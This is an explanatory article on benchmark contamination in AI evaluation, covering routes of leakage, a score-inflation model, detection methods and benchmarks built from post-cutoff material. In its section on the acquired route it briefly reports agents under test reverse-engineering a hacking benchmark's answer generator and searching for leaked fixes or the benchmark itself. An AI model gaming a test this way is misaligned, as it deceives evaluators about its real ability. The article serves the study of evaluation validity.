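# Keeping AI benchmarks valid when models train on the web

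## What contamination is and how it distorts a score

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes two parts: a test dataset, whose entries pair an input with the desired output, and a metric, which turns a model's successes and failures into a single number. An item is one entry together with whatever is used to mark it. MATH, for example, has a test set of 5,000 competition problems, and a model gets an item right if its final answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. SWE-bench Verified has 500 items. In each one, the model receives a bug report from a public software project and has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. On both benchmarks, the score is the share of items the model gets right.

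Developers, the organisations that train and own the models, cite these scores when they announce new releases. Companies use the scores to decide which tools to buy, as Ganhotra notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to play a central part in deciding which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act.

Whether a score deserves that weight depends partly on the text the model was trained on. Language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model's parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) are adjusted to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then uses a smaller, more selective set of data, such as worked answers and automatically marked tasks, to turn the predictor into an assistant. Anthropic's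 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the training data as public information from the internet (some of it collected by the company's own web crawler), public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff, the date after which no new material was added, but outsiders have only the company's statement as evidence.

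Benchmarks are on the same web that models train on. Their makers often publish the items with the answers, and other people copy, translate and discuss them, so anyone who collects public pages in bulk is likely to collect some test items too. Developers try to filter these out, with mixed success.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the effect of contamination to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by having seen the answer key. Nobody can tell them apart from the score alone. A high score is evidence of ability only if the test-taker hadn't already seen the answers, and this is harder to check for a model because the examiner usually can't inspect its training data.

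Contamination occurs when information about an item's answer reaches a model by a route other than the ability the benchmark claims to measure. Whether prior exposure counts as contamination therefore depends on what the benchmark tests. If a model learned the capital of Mongolia from an encyclopedia, its answer is still valid on a test of general knowledge, because that test measures recall of what the model has read. But a competition problem no longer measures mathematical reasoning if the model can reproduce the published solution from memory.

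### Five routes to the answer

Most earlier classifications sort contamination by features such as how severe the exposure was or how the training text overlaps with the test. Angulo and colleagues sort it by the remedy that each kind defeats, which is more useful to someone who has to run a test. They identify five routes. In one, information reaches the model during the test itself. In the other four, it reaches the model in training, and the routes differ in what the information was about: the item, the material behind the item, the event that settled its answer, or only the kind of item.

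On the direct route, the item itself is in the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appears word for word in a post-training dataset for Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores, and has since fixed the error. A paraphrase or translation of an item also counts as direct, because the criterion is whether holding the item out would have prevented the exposure.

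On the derivative route, a model trains on the material a test item was written from, though the item itself never leaked. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genomics benchmark whose makers wrote the items from published case reports that were also in the model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a case from a real test. The hidden tests for one item require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the item included the detail that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the web framework Django. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had information from Django's release notes.

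These two routes are less distinct than the definitions suggest. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce reference fixes or details of the task text verbatim for certain items, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The bug reports and fixes were in public repositories before anyone made a benchmark from them, so an item's text is largely the same as its source's. Reproducing that text therefore looks like direct contamination, even though holding the benchmark out would not have kept the text from the models.

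The temporal route affects items whose answers became known after the evidence the model is meant to reason from. For example, a benchmark might ask a model to work out from older evidence which gene causes a disease. If the training cutoff falls after the discovery, the model can recall the gene instead. This can happen even when the item is new and a search of the training data for its wording finds nothing.

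The distributional route is the hardest to identify. The test items are new and private, but they follow a pattern so common in training data that the model can skip the reasoning they are meant to require. According to work by Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), which Angulo and colleagues cite, models that do well on newly written mathematical word problems often fail when someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. Angulo and colleagues partly accept the objection that learning a common type of problem is just learning. They set no threshold, and ask the evaluator (whoever runs the test and reports the score) to choose a family of harmless changes before scoring and then report accuracy with and without them. They consider a gap larger than chance would explain to be evidence of this route, but not proof.

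Contamination by the acquired route happens only during the test. An agent, meaning a model that can run commands and use tools, may solve a bug-fixing task by finding the real fix in the project's version history, or may find the whole benchmark with a web search. Angulo and colleagues also describe a July 2026 case in which agents under test at OpenAI worked out within hours how a hacking benchmark generates its answers, so they could produce the answer to any task. The benchmark's builders can't rule out this kind of contamination in advance because it depends on what a particular model does in a particular run.

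| Route | What closes it | What fails to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Holding items out; removing them from training data | – |
| Derivative | Tracking where source material has appeared; items that need several sources combined | Holding items out |
| Temporal | Items about matters still unsettled at the training cutoff | Control of the sources, which predate the outcome |
| Distributional | Altered versions of items; regenerating items from a published procedure | Writing new items after the cutoff |
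| Acquired | A clean test environment, no network access, review of the agent's transcript | Any remedy applied to training data |

The central claim of Angulo and colleagues, shown in the table, is that a held-out set, meaning items that nobody publishes, blocks only the direct route, in which the text of the items enters the training data. The case reports are still online, the gene's discovery is still known, and an agent with a browser can still search for anything that leaks.

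Part of this is true by definition, because the taxonomy defines the direct route as exposure that holding out the test data would have prevented. The rest of the claim is that the other routes occur in practice, and the evidence for that is uneven. Several research groups have documented acquired answers, but the derivative route had no name until this taxonomy.

It's also unclear how consistently other people would apply the scheme. Angulo and colleagues built it to support a disclosure form for published scores. They had two outside coders record what documents such as system cards and benchmark papers disclosed. The coders' agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight questions, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some of these values are low because almost no document addressed the derivative or distributional routes, and when nearly every answer is "absent",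 the measure can fall close to 0 even if the coders mostly agree. The disagreement about the acquired route was real, and more than half of the remaining disagreement was about whether the route was open at all in a given test. The five routes make a good checklist for an evaluator, but two evaluators may fill it in differently.

### What exposure does to the number

A small model of the score shows why any of this matters for a ranking. Call an item exposed if contamination has reached it and clean if not. Let a be a model's accuracy on clean items, m its accuracy on exposed items, and c the exposed share of the benchmark. The published score S is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by how many items are of each kind:

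S = (1 − c)a + cm = a + c(m − a)

The term c(m − a) is the inflation. If a model solves 60% of clean items (a = 0.60) and 95% of exposed ones (m = 0.95), and 30% of the benchmark's items appeared in its training data (c = 0.30), its score is 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.705. On a 1,000-item test, it would solve 420 of the 700 clean items and 285 of the 300 exposed ones.

A better model, with a = 0.65 and the same m, that trained on only 5% of the items scores 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.665. This is four points lower than the weaker model's score, even though the better model is five points better at the task. The weaker model would match 0.665 after training on only about 19% of the items, which is the value of c that solves 0.60 + 0.35c = 0.665.

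If two models have the same c and m, the better one stays ahead, but the gap between their scores is only (1 − c) times the gap between their true accuracies, or 70% in this example. The gap shrinks because the weaker model's true accuracy is further below m, so it gains more from the same leak. A difference in exposure can reverse the ranking, and models from developers who crawl at different times and filter in different ways will rarely have the same c.

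S alone can't reveal contamination, because a score of 0.705 fits both the contaminated model above and an uncontaminated model with a = 0.705. An evaluator who knew which items were exposed could get the value of a directly by scoring only the others. OpenAI's researchers tried this for GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) by discarding items that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, though they note that GPT-2's developers had already run a similar overlap check.

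The formula assumes that exposure improves a model's performance only on the exposed items, and that exposure is all or nothing, with the same m for every exposed item. Experiments have cast doubt on both assumptions.

### How much exposure it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, deliberately contaminated models to see how the effect grows. They mixed copies of the MATH test set into filtered web text and used it to train models of five sizes from scratch, from 34 million to 344 million parameters. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, using 0, 1, 3, 10, 32 and so on up to 3,162 copies. The copies replaced ordinary text, so models of the same size trained on the same total amount of text.

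With 10 copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as the uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the ceiling. Larger models gained more from any given number of copies. In the formula, m therefore depends on the model's size and on how often the item appeared in its training data.

A leak can evidently change a model well before it changes the score. Cross-entropy is a finer measure than the score because it captures how badly a model predicts each token of the reference solutions. After training on a single copy of the test set, almost all the models had a lower cross-entropy than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate an uncontaminated model could reach with unlimited computing power. That estimate deserves some caution because it relies on extending a fitted curve to infinity.

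These copy counts shouldn't be applied to frontier models. Schaeffer and colleagues trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 6.9 billion tokens for their largest model, and the MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long. A hundred copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data and about a fifth of the smallest's. An ordinary web crawl is unlikely to contain a benchmark in such proportions. When the team kept training on fresh text, the advantage from contamination shrank, and it shrank sooner in larger models, which suggests that the share of the training data matters more than the raw count. Scores also depended on temperature, a setting for how randomly the model picks each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut scores roughly in half at low contamination and by a factor of up to 40 at high contamination.

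Some evidence from larger models also supports the effect of size. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2025 machine translation experiment by Kocyigit and colleagues, in which contamination inflated scores about 2.5 times as much at 8 billion parameters as at 1 billion. If this holds more widely, contamination can reverse the ranking of two models with identical exposure, because the larger one has the higher m.

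The assumption that only exposed items benefit held up well in the MATH experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. In both cases, accuracy fell to the level of the uncontaminated models, which was practically zero, so the contaminated models had memorised solutions without learning anything they could use elsewhere.

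Spiesberger and colleagues got a different result with a more capable model. They fine-tuned (further trained) a finished 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both the seen and unseen halves. On ZebraLogic, it rose by 11.5 points on seen items and 6.5 on unseen ones. Training on semantic duplicates, which are differently worded examples that teach the model enough to solve a test item, had a similar effect on MuSR.

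The gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, which is evidence against the model simply having become better at reasoning. The comparison for MuSR is weak, though, because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on the related test. The two experiments probably disagree because their models started with such different abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues' models could hardly do mathematics, so they had nothing to build on except the memorised text. Olmo 3 could already reason a little, and it trained on step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5.

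The Olmo 3 result is more worrying for an evaluator because dropping the exposed items doesn't correct the score. If a model's accuracy would be a without exposure, and exposure to some items adds g to its accuracy on all the others, then scoring only the unexposed items gives a + g instead of a. In the MuSR experiment, g was about 20 points. Accuracy on the exposed and unexposed halves rose together, so an evaluator comparing them would have seen almost no difference and could easily have concluded that the benchmark was clean.

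## Checking whether a benchmark has already leaked

How much an evaluator can learn about a leak depends mostly on what the developer shares. If the training data is public, the evaluator can search it for the test items. If only the model's parameters are public, the evaluator can look for signs of exposure in the probability the model assigns to a given text. Most commercial developers release neither, so the evaluator can only examine the model's answers. The less directly a check examines the training data, the harder its result is to interpret, especially when it finds no sign of a leak.

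### Searching the training data

The standard search uses n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The evaluator splits every item into n-grams and flags any training document that contains one. OpenAI searched for 13-word runs when it checked GPT-3 and for 50-character strings when it checked GPT-4. A long match shows that at least part of the item's text was in the data, but not that the score rose. Schaeffer and colleagues' models did about as badly after training on ten copies of a test set as after training on none. If the search finds no match, the evaluator can safely conclude only that the data contains no verbatim copy.

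This search misses benchmark items that have been reworded. One item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Spiesberger and colleagues found a function in Olmo 3's training data that does the same job by a different method, with different variable names and a different description. A model that learns from this function can solve the item, but the two texts share little wording.

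To find such semantic duplicates, the team searched by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers), and texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the texts are. The team embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total, in two days on eight high-end processors. For each test item and each of five training datasets, they picked 100 documents from the most similar 0.1%. They used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to identify duplicates among these, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to recheck the ones it flagged. They needed this check because two texts can share a topic without either helping to solve the other. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were duplicates.

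The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of items from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, even though the Olmo team had already filtered its data. Spiesberger and colleagues ran the filters from several model releases on these duplicates, and none removed more than 6.5%.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13-word overlap) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
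| GPT-4 (50-character match) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3 (full pipeline) | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full pipeline) | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The MBPP figure is more reliable than the CodeForces one. An item counts as leaked if even one of its many candidates is judged a duplicate, so each extra candidate adds a chance of error. On hand-labelled pairs, the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. If its errors were independent, an item with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would have a 99.7% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.945^100). The recheck should remove many of these, but even a 1% error rate would produce a false positive for 63% of such items. Errors can't explain the MBPP result, because about 40% of its closest matches were duplicates, far more than the judge's error rate would produce. For CodeForces,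 the share of items whose single closest match was a duplicate, 28%, is more reliable because the judge has only one chance to be wrong on each item. The search can also undercount leaks, because it covered little of the pretraining data and the judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task is a special case of the other.

It's also debatable whether every duplicate is contamination. The solutions to MBPP's problems are routines that programmers write all the time, so any large collection of code will contain them. Learning them from ordinary code is legitimate if the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model knows common routines, but the duplicates seriously undermine the benchmark if it is meant to measure whether a model can work out a new function.

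Spiesberger and colleagues then tested how much duplicates affect scores at a realistic rate. Since 40% of the closest 0.1% of documents were duplicates, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples each. To match that rate, the contaminated runs included four artificial duplicates of each of 125 items from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short stories, for a total of 500. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained without the duplicates on the other 125 items, for which neither group had seen duplicates.

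The "realistic" dose comes from a different benchmark, because the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. For Olmo 3, the gap opened only between the fifth and tenth passes, and about 6 of the gap's 11 points correspond to a drop in the clean model's accuracy. The two Qwen models are better evidence, because their contaminated versions were already ahead after five passes and their clean versions didn't get worse.

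The evidence that such gains are narrow is weaker still. The control for MuSR is near chance, and the control for ZebraLogic's logic puzzles consists of science questions. In a separate experiment, training on duplicates of MBPP items raised accuracy on HumanEval, another Python benchmark, from 55% to 67%. That gain is bigger than the one on MBPP itself, and it looks a lot like the model getting better at Python. A more convincing control used documents that were close to MuSR items in the embedding search but weren't duplicates. Training on them barely changed the MuSR score, so a shared topic isn't enough to produce the gain.

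When training data is public, outsiders can also search it for test questions. In July 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, a 30-billion-parameter model, and disclosed its training data. According to the consortium's account, summarised in The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), people outside the project then found rephrased test questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, in the data. The consortium had meant to include only rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks, and had selected them by the label "train". But GPQA has no practice set, and Hugging Face, which hosts it, files its test questions under that label by default.

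The leak was not apparent from the scores, because Soofi S improved from 32.3 to 43.4 points on the affected GPQA tasks during training, in line with its progress on other tests. The consortium dropped GPQA and recalculated the overall results for all the models in its comparison, and the ranking stayed the same. It now compares its training data with the test questions instead of relying on labels. A developer that keeps its data private could make the same mistake without anyone outside finding out.

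### Reading the model's probabilities

Many developers publish a model's parameters but not its training data. An evaluator can then run the model on any text and see the probability it assigns to each token. Unusually high probabilities on a benchmark's text could mean that the model trained on it, or just that the text is ordinary. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), which gets around this problem by comparing the model with itself.

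CoDeC measures how a model's predictions of one benchmark item change when another item from the same benchmark comes before it. The extra item usually helps if the benchmark is new to the model, because it shows the benchmark's style, format and vocabulary. A model that trained on the benchmark has already learned these, and the extra text tends to disrupt its recall.

The evaluator first computes L(x), the average log-probability of the tokens in item x. Next, the evaluator draws another item z at random, places it before x, and computes L(x | z), again averaging over the tokens of x only. The change in confidence is

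Δ(x) = L(x | z) − L(x)

and the score for a benchmark of N items is the share whose confidence falls:

CoDeC score = (1/N) Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If 870 of 1,000 items become harder to predict, the score is 87%. Zawalski and colleagues average Δ over five random draws and ignore the first ten tokens of x, because the switch from one text to another distorts their probabilities. A hundred items are enough for a stable score.

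CoDeC was tested on 13 models with known training data. Given a random dataset that a model had trained on and another that it hadn't, CoDeC scored the first higher 99.9% of the time. The best of three older methods did so 89.6% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time.

Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign of contamination, 60% to 80% as ambiguous, and below 60% as no evidence of contamination. They also recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark, including one too old to have seen it. Even an unseen dataset can score as high as 60% if its items have little in common, because an extra item then acts as noise.

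A high CoDeC score means the model has learned the benchmark's patterns, but not necessarily from the benchmark itself. When the team fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had never seen. Detecting this wider learning could be useful in cases like the MuSR experiment, where gains spread to unseen items.

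A high CoDeC score can also be wrong. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B scores above 99% on every dataset. Its confidence falls even when the extra text is identical to the item, apparently because its training for chat and reasoning makes it tend to end the text and start a dialogue. Before concluding that a model trained on a benchmark, an evaluator should therefore run CoDeC on text the model can't have seen, such as text that first appeared after its training cutoff.

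Low CoDeC scores are harder to trust. For seen data, the main validation used large parts of the models' training data, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, and in the benchmark experiments the team fine-tuned models directly on the benchmarks. Neither shows that CoDeC would detect a test set that appeared a few times among trillions of tokens. Larger models also tend to score lower, which Zawalski and colleagues attribute to less reliance on memorisation. But in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, larger models gained more from the same exposure to test data, so a low score for a very large model could also mean that CoDeC missed a leak.

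### Asking the model to recite

If an evaluator can see only a model's answers, the simplest check is to show the model part of an item and ask for the rest. OpenAI automated this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug-fixing tasks. For each item, GPT-5 received the identifier, the description, the reference fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get another model to produce the same information. One model judge rated how much each reply revealed about the item. Another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in the strongest cases, and people then reviewed those cases.

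Some of the recalled text was very specific. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only an item's identifier, reproduced the line numbers of the change and the new pattern for checking usernames.

An exact match this long and specific is close to proof that the text was in the training data, whether it came from the benchmark or from the public repository behind it. The match doesn't measure how much training on that text affected the score.

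A model's failure to recite a benchmark proves very little about whether it trained on the questions. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, tried a similar check on Qwen2.5-Math, which had trained on practice questions from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. They gave it the first 40% of each question and let it continue 16 times. At least one continuation reached the right answer for 39.8% of the questions in their original wording, but for only 17.6% after the team paraphrased them, even though the model's exposure was the same in both cases. The check would weaken in the same way if a developer trained a model on paraphrases, by accident or on purpose, and the model was then tested on the original wording.

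### What leaked knowledge is worth on a flawed test

OpenAI combined the recall test with a February 2026 audit of 138 items that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each item, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required code details that the description doesn't specify, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentions. The sample consisted of items that were hard for models, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 flawed items still make up 16% of its 500.

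One flawed item requires a change to Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails with an import error. Someone who has read the later version of Pylint would know the right name. GPT-5.2 had the same kind of advantage from knowing about the `edit_only` parameter.

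It helps to split the chance of passing such an item into two factors:

P(pass) = r × h

Here r is the probability that the fix works, and h is the probability that a working fix also matches the unstated detail. For illustration, say two models are equally good programmers, with r = 0.9. If one has to guess the detail and h = 0.05, it passes 4.5% of the time. If the other has seen the real fix and h = 0.9, it passes 81% of the time. A leak therefore raises pass rates most on the flawed items, where skill alone rarely produces a pass. As models improve and r approaches 1 for all of them, the remaining differences in their pass rates on these items come almost entirely from h.

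On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those items are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the top score had improved over the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the passes may have been good guesses, since a model familiar with a project's conventions can sometimes predict a name.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as a replacement. The same probing had revealed fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Within eight months, the top score on Pro's 731 public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

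OpenAI then audited Pro and withdrew its recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious items for two separate reviews. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, with five reviewing each item, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

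These figures suggest that models were passing broken items. A model that failed all of them could score at most 72.6% by the agents' count, or 65.9% by the engineers'. Some of the gap between those limits and the 80.3% score comes from lax tests, which let incomplete fixes through. The agents found this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. Subtracting those shares leaves about 4 points by the agents' count, or 5 by the engineers', for passes on items with other faults, such as unstated requirements. Leaked knowledge could explain these passes, but so could good guesses, and not every item that reviewers called broken is impossible. The recall test had made Pro look like the safer choice, but it didn't measure the quality of the items.

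### Comparing the score with a reference set

Another approach ignores where an answer came from and looks only at whether the performance carries over. ConStat, which Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev published in 2024, compares a model's score S on the suspect benchmark with its score R on a reference set. The reference set can be a reworded version of the benchmark, new items in the same style, or a related benchmark. Since the two tests may differ in difficulty, the evaluator first uses a group of other models to fit a curve f that predicts S from R. The suspicious part of the score is the excess over the prediction:

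δ = S − f(R)

Suppose that models that score 60% on the reference set usually score 64% on the benchmark. If the suspect model scores 60% on the reference set and 75% on the benchmark, then δ, the difference between its actual and expected benchmark scores, is 11 points. The evaluator then resamples the data to check whether a gap of that size could be due to chance.

A large δ means that the model does better on this benchmark than its performance elsewhere would predict. This is often the most useful fact for deciding whether to believe a score, even though it doesn't establish how the gap arose. A δ near zero doesn't rule out a leak. If the other models saw the same leak, the curve f already includes the inflation, and if the reference set is too similar to the benchmark, a leak can raise both scores. For example, new stories in the style of MuSR would not have revealed Olmo 3's contamination.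 Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a control benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance, but their own trouble with controls shows that one is hard to find.

### Cutting off the reasoning

Leaks are also harder to detect in models that write out their reasoning, because these models may solve the original and reference items equally well. When allowed to write out its reasoning, Qwen2.5-Math got 95.8% on GSM8K questions it had trained on and 96.2% on altered versions. The zero-CoT (chain-of-thought) probe, which Lan and colleagues introduced in May 2026, removes the written reasoning. Without it, a model can often still answer a question it has memorised but usually can't answer one it needs to work out.

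Even without its reasoning trace, a strong model may do some arithmetic internally, so the probe also uses reference items with the same logic but different numbers and wording. One GSM8K question describes a stack of 6 books that is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, and asks for the average number of pages per book, which is 160. The reference version has 5 notebooks, 15 inches and 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270, and having memorised 160 doesn't help a model find it.

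The evaluator cuts off an open model's reasoning by starting its reply with the words that introduce a final answer, so the model can only fill in the result. The evaluator has to tell a closed model to give only the answer. The probe flags the benchmark if accuracy is significantly higher on the original items than on the reference items.

On questions from the MATH training set, Qwen2.5-Math correctly answered 49.3% of the originals, 43.1% of paraphrases with the original numbers, and 31.3% of reference versions with new numbers. This sign of leakage therefore survives rewording, unlike recitation. Because the new numbers might simply have been harder to handle without written steps, the comparison needs a control. On GSM1K, a benchmark published after the model's training cutoff, the model correctly answered 23.3% of the originals and 22.2% of the reference versions, a difference that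 could be due to chance.

The probe's headline result, which Lan and colleagues call contamination confidence, is easy to misread. They start from the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no contamination. For p below 1/e (about 0.37), they compute

B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p) and C = B / (B + 1)

B is an upper limit on how strongly the data can favour contamination, and C converts it to a number between 0.5 and 1. With p = 0.05, B is about 2.5 and C about 0.71. A C of 0.5 means that the probe found no evidence of contamination, not that the odds are even. Because B is an upper limit, C is the highest probability of contamination that the evidence could justify for someone who started out undecided.

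GPT-4o had a C above 0.85 on both GSM8K and MATH-500 (a 500-item subset of MATH), which corresponds to a p-value below about 0.016. GPT-5.1's C was about 0.5, but Lan and colleagues explicitly draw no conclusion from this about its training data. For closed models, the probe can use only the answers and needs roughly 200 to 500 items, whereas 50 to 100 are enough if token probabilities are available. The probe also depends on the model following the instruction not to reason. GPT-5.1 did so more than 98% of the time, but later models may not.

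A positive result shows that the model has a shortcut from particular questions to their answers, which breaks when the numbers change. A negative result rules out only a shortcut strong enough to detect. Lan and colleagues' method of building reference items also works only for questions with numbers. They tried to evade the probe by training a model on both renumbered and paraphrased questions, but the probe still flagged the model. If such training did teach a model to solve the hidden reference items, they would accept the negative result because the model would have learned the underlying problem. An evaluator interested in general mathematical ability might not accept it, since the skill could still be limited to one benchmark's types of problem.

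### Why a clean result proves little for reasoning models

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten older detection methods on reasoning models. They trained models on half the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked solutions, and checked whether each method could tell those questions from the other half. Several could at first, but most did worse after a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers, even though the scores remained inflated. When the team contaminated models that were already good at reasoning, scores rose by 3 to 12 points on average, but most methods did little better than guessing.

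This appears to be because these models do more than memorise solutions. Wang and colleagues found that contamination raised the models' confidence by a similar amount on the seen and unseen halves of a benchmark. Most of the ten methods depend on a gap between seen and unseen questions, so they have nothing left to measure.

CoDeC and the zero-CoT probe weren't among the ten. Both judge a whole benchmark at once, so they can add up signals too weak to identify any single item. The probe may hold up better, since it flagged Lan and colleagues' contaminated models even though they had also gone through reinforcement learning. But those models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the team had contaminated them heavily, with six paraphrases of every item. CoDeC has already failed on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B, although it raised a false alarm rather than missing contamination.

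For now, when testers can't see a model's training data, strong evidence of a leak can justify rejecting a benchmark score, but finding no such evidence can't justify trusting the score. Wang and colleagues propose that developers publish intermediate versions of their models so that others can test each stage before later training hides signs of a leak, but developers who want to hide a leak have little reason to agree.

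## Collecting items that appeared after training

An evaluator can avoid having to show that an old benchmark is clean by scoring models on items drawn from material that first appeared after the training cutoff. A model can't have memorised a competition problem written after its cutoff. The evaluator picks a source that regularly publishes material with dates, takes only what appeared after the model's cutoff, obtains reference answers and scores the model. The evaluator has to retire the items after a few months, because developers can train on them like any other published text.

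Whether an item is fresh depends on the model's training cutoff. If two models have cutoffs c₁ and c₂, an item dated t is fresh for both only if t > max(c₁, c₂). A fair comparison of the two therefore has to leave out items dated between the cutoffs, even though they are still valid for testing the older model.

### Competitions, papers and bug reports

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, began with mathematics competitions, whose organisers vet the problems for originality. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, aiming to start within hours or days of each competition.

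They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school competition. Since the problems may be harder in one year than the other, they used human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. A model that matched the contestant at a given percentile in 2025 should also match the contestant at that percentile in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this method predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The method assumes that the two groups of contestants were equally able and that people and models find the same problems hard, but errors in these assumptions are unlikely to explain a 40-point gap. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition.

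Competitions soon became too easy for models. The best model released before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on it, and a year later GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 edition. MathArena has since retired its competitions and moved to new research papers, as Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Benchmarks*. For ArXivMath, its set of questions that each have a single final answer, GPT-6 Astra screens the abstracts of recent papers and rejects about 95% of them. It then writes a question from the full text of each remaining paper and checks that the paper supports the answer, and a person reviews the result. In the August 2026 edition, 25 of the 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem.

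Each monthly edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of review to produce, and the team retires it after three months. Testing a model on the questions can cost more than writing them. Gemini 4 Argon averages $11.49 per problem across MathArena, so one pass through the August questions would cost about $650 at that rate. The team skipped the July edition for lack of money. On the October edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4%, Gemini 4 Argon 83.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 79.8%.

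LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, does the same with programming problems from contest sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces. They found that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards, which suggested that the models had trained on earlier ones.

Software projects supply longer tasks. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) describes the usual way to build them. The evaluator collects pull requests (proposed code changes) that fix a reported issue, sets up the project, and runs its tests before and after the fix. The evaluator then keeps the tasks whose test results change consistently. Setting up each project takes the most labour, so SWE-bench-Live automates it with an agent, RepoLaunch, which reads the documentation, tries commands and debugs the failures.

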